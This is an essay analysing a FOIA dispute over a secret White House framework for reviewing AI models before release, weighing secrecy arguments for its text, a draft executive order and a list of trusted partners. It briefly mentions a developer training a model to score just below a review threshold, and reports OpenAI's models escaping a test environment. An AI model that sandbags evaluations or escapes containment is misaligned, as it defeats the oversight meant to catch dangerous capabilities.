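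Protect Democracy narrowed its request that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides also reached an agreement, though this seems to have been about how the agencies would produce records, not a promise to release them all. On 30 October ONCD wrote on behalf of all four agencies that it was withholding all 30 relevant records and that no part of them could reasonably be separated and released. The letter came with a Vaughn index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes.

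| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed | How the index describes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (another statute), 5 (privileged communications) | A Word document |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 | Includes discussion of legal authorities between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel |
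| 28 messages to AI developers, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential commercial information) | Identify trusted partners, taken from confidential customer lists that ONCD received for national security purposes |

The index includes nothing described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. Written terms may not exist, or the agencies may not have found them. Secrecy about the software flaws that GOLD EAGLE handles is easy to justify until they are fixed, but that doesn't justify hiding what a company agrees to when it joins.

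Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and there seems to have been no ruling or further release since.

### The government's best case

ONCD warned in its letter that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". Disclosing some of this information plausibly could. An unreleased model that can break into well-protected systems is worth stealing. According to press reports cited in Protect Democracy's memorandum, the government keeps such a model in a high-security environment for the 30-day review, logs access to it and restricts access by the company's own employees. If the framework gives the location or describes the safeguards, it could help a spy plan a theft.

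The list of trusted partners might be even more useful to a spy. There are reportedly about 100 of them, and an attacker needs to break into only one. Suppose each partner independently has a 0.1% chance of being broken into during the early-access period. The chance that at least one is broken into is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. If publishing the list raised each partner's risk to 0.5%, that chance would be about 39%. These rates are invented, but they show how a small increase in each partner's risk could greatly increase the overall risk.

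Publishing the tests could also do harm. The tasks might show what the NSA thinks hackers could soon do and which defences it considers weak. A developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to score just below the threshold, though companies inside the process may already know enough to try this.

The government also needs the companies' cooperation. It asked for confidential customer lists, and companies may refuse to supply them again if the lists become public. The trial judge in the HSBC case accepted a similar argument about foreign regulators.

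Other defences are weaker. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that defenders of the secrecy have also said the document is still evolving. But agencies often revise published rules, and readers can tell which version they have from a date on the first page. The executive order also does not require anyone to publish the framework, but that is not a reason to keep it secret.

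### The seven-page framework

The government's best arguments for secrecy concern particular details, such as where officials keep a model or what score triggers a review. Withholding those details is suitable because it could make theft or evasion less likely. The same can't be said of withholding the ordinary rules of the review, such as which office a developer contacts, what happens if it disagrees with the NSA, or whether the developer may release the model on day 31. It is hard to think of an attack that publishing these rules would make easier.

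Some of the rules are already public in outline. According to press reports, the framework covers closed models whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security, excludes open-source models, and doesn't define its key terms clearly. These reports rely on unnamed sources and may be wrong in places, so the full text would still reveal something new. But staff at several companies have seen the text, and a foreign intelligence service is more likely than a state legislator to get a copy from one of them.

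Even if a few passages are dangerous, withholding all seven pages fails the necessity step, because officials could black out the security arrangements and any benchmark details or move them into a separate classified document. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) suggested a similar approach in August, when they asked the administration to explain its standards for restricting AI models in an unclassified reply, "with a classified annex if necessary". Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

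Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares the framework to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. The comparison is a good one because bank examiners keep many of their findings about individual banks confidential but enforce public rules. With AI, the arrangement is reversed, because developers have published many of their own test results while the White House has kept its rules secret.

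The government has even published test results. In a June letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) praised its AI testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for publishing research on security weaknesses in Chinese models. This makes it harder to argue that the government can't safely disclose anything about how it reviews AI, though it doesn't show that every result is safe to publish, because testing a rival's product is different from testing an unreleased American one.

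Since the necessity step rules out complete secrecy, balancing matters mainly for borderline passages, such as a general description of the threshold. Protect Democracy filed declarations from people who said the secrecy harmed them. These people support the lawsuit and some have money at stake, so their claims need checking.

Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that test AI systems for safety, is the most persuasive of the investors because he supports government review before release. The memorandum quotes him as saying that investors can put a price on a burdensome rule if they know what it is, but not on an "unknowable" one. A startup that builds testing tools now has to guess what the government wants tested. Tom Chavez, another investor, argued that secret rules favour established companies, because startups don't have lobbyists or invitations to private meetings. That seems right,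 although the uncertainty had not stopped Chavez, who was about to finance two new AI companies.

Arthur Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation software using AI models. Legion lost access to two Anthropic models without notice after the directive of 12 June. Publishing the framework would not have prevented that, because the government used export-control powers seven weeks before the date on the framework. Rothrock's stronger complaint is that Legion can't now find out whether its competitors are trusted partners, or how to apply to become one.

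The loss to lawmakers is harder to dismiss. Josh Becker, a California state senator, said that "the Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". His colleagues were considering a bill on AI standards that might overlap with the framework, and federal officials had reportedly suggested that federal policy could override state AI laws.

Allies face the same problem. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In September the UK's AI Security Institute reportedly missed the chance to test new American models because US officials wanted to go first. If the framework requires companies to let US officials go first, the British government has good reason to want to see that requirement, and knowing about it wouldn't help anyone attack a computer.

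The complaint also claims that outside evaluators need to know whether the government tests for failures like the one in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment. This is a weaker argument for releasing the framework because the answer may be in the classified benchmarks, which the lawsuit doesn't seek.

Delay makes these losses worse, because officials may apply the hidden rules each time a company submits a new model, and the public keeps finding out too late to object. A declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026) quotes a commentator's warning that White House discretion could "harden into the permanent structure of frontier AI governance". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the President on 9 September to release the framework. Hiding the ordinary rules gives almost no protection, so even a modest public interest in them should be enough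 to justify releasing them.

### The draft order

Protect Democracy asked which laws allow the government to run the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The government identified only one record in reply, a draft executive order from 24 May. The order Trump signed cites only the President's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", without naming a statute.

Hiding the draft's wording can't protect much, because any wording it shares with the signed order or an earlier leaked draft is already public. Lawfare notes that the signed order is nearly identical to the leaked draft, which *Politico* published on 22 May, two days before the date on the withheld one. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, lists two notable changes between the May draft and the final text. The government's access period fell from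 up to 90 days to 30, and officials now had to consult the Secretary of Commerce.

Withholding the legal discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel is suitable, because officials who don't get frank advice may break the law by accident. The government does not claim that any of the draft is classified, so the public isn't being asked to accept a hidden danger.

The government could keep its lawyers' advice private and still publish one sentence naming the statute or constitutional power it relies on, or saying that it relies only on the President's general powers and companies' consent. Hiding the legal authority makes it hard for Congress or a court to decide whether officials have exceeded their powers, and an attacker would gain nothing useful from knowing it. This is the dispute's clearest example of secrecy that fails the necessity step, and the one-sentence statement would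 fix it without releasing the draft.

### The trusted partners

Of everything in the three groups of records, the partner names in the 28 messages are the best candidate for secrecy. Thieves could use the names to choose targets, and a developer's rivals could use them to poach its most important customers. Proportionality therefore supports withholding the names as long as the partners have a model that other people can't get.

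But the messages fill 46 pages, and names are easy to black out. The remaining text might include the conditions partners must meet or how long they have access, or it might be only pleasantries. If some of that text would reveal the names, for example by describing a company in enough detail to identify it, officials could withhold it too, but they should have to show this for each message.

The index's stated reason also covers less than it seems to, because the government's decision to approve somebody on a developer's customer list isn't the developer's information, even though the list is. The earliest message is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the written rules. They may have used sensible interim criteria, but without seeing those criteria, outsiders can't tell whether one bank got a powerful security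 tool ahead of its competitor for a good reason.

Suspicion of favouritism isn't far-fetched. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of using its regulatory power to play companies off against one another. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by calling it a supply-chain risk (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). The ruling shows why "national security" may not be enough to reassure a company that wasn't chosen as a trusted partner. However, the case concerned a different decision and area of law, and it does not show that anyone chose trusted partners unfairly.

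The government could address much of this concern without publishing the names. It could disclose the selection criteria, the number of partners, their sectors and how many are foreign. A congressional committee or an inspector general could read the full list and check whether officials applied the criteria consistently. Officials could also ask each partner whether it objects to being named, since some may want the publicity.

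Once a model is on general release, a list of its early users is less useful to a thief, so the government should reconsider whether to publish the list. Publishing it automatically might be too hasty, because a partner that will probably get the next model early remains a target. But it would be hard to justify indefinitely withholding the names of organisations that have left the programme.

### Can officials classify a record after someone asks for it?

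The official's August remark implied that the framework was unclassified, yet by 30 October the government was withholding it under Exemption 1. The remark may have been careless or about something else. Alternatively, officials may have classified the framework after Protect Democracy requested it.

Classifying a record after someone requests it under FOIA would not automatically be illegal. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the general rules on classification and allows this if the government has not already properly released the information to the public. Officials must decide on each document separately, and the agency's head, its deputy head or a designated senior official must take part in or direct the decision. The order forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

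Showing the framework to selected companies at the 4 August meetings probably didn't count as releasing it to the public, so that wouldn't prevent later classification. But people normally need a security clearance to read classified material, so if company staff without clearances read the framework that day, it was presumably unclassified. The government would then have to explain what had become more dangerous by October. The text might have changed, or someone might have noticed a risk that others had missed, but a threat of disclosure would not itself be a new danger.

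The letter's phrase "grave damage" also doesn't exactly match any of the three classification levels in the 2009 order, which cover information whose release could cause "damage", "serious damage" or "exceptionally grave damage". This may be loose drafting, but a judge could reasonably ask which level officials chose, who chose it and when.

### What a court would probably decide

A US judge will ask whether an exemption covers each record, not whether the secrecy is proportionate. The government needs only one valid exemption for each part it withholds, and judges usually defer to it on national security.

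The government has a good chance of keeping the framework secret under Exemption 1 if it can show that officials classified it properly. Executive Order 14409 doesn't forbid classifying the framework, although Protect Democracy's reading of the order is persuasive evidence that nobody originally planned to. The official's anonymous remark to a reporter is also unlikely to settle the matter, because courts generally hold the government to a disclosure only if it was official and documented.

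Even so, classification rarely justifies withholding every word. Officials normally have to mark which portions of a document are classified, and they would have to release the unclassified portions if they could separate them and no other exemption applied. A judge could read all seven pages in a few minutes, and the conflict between the August remark and the October letter is a good reason to do so.

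If Exemption 1 fails, the other grounds for withholding the framework look weaker. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 under Exemption 3. That law protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government, and it does not obviously cover rules that officials wrote themselves.

Exemption 5 protects discussions before a decision, but since *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) agencies have not been able to use it to hide the rules they apply. The government's claim about presidential communications might avoid this limit, because that privilege can cover final documents. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected a claim of that privilege for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it well beyond the President's close advisers. The same reasoning may apply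 to the AI framework, which the White House showed to people outside the government.

The government is more likely to win on the partner names. Companies usually keep customer lists confidential, so Exemption 4 fits the names fairly well even if they aren't properly classified. The judge might still order the government to release the surrounding text.

It will probably keep most of the draft order secret too, since Exemption 5 is meant to protect drafts and legal advice. Protect Democracy could argue that the government adopted the draft as its legal position by citing it in an index as the record of its authority, but that citation is weak evidence of adoption. FOIA also covers only existing records, so a judge can't use it to make officials write the one sentence needed to explain their legal authority. Congress could demand that explanation, or require the government to publish it as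 a condition of funding the programme.
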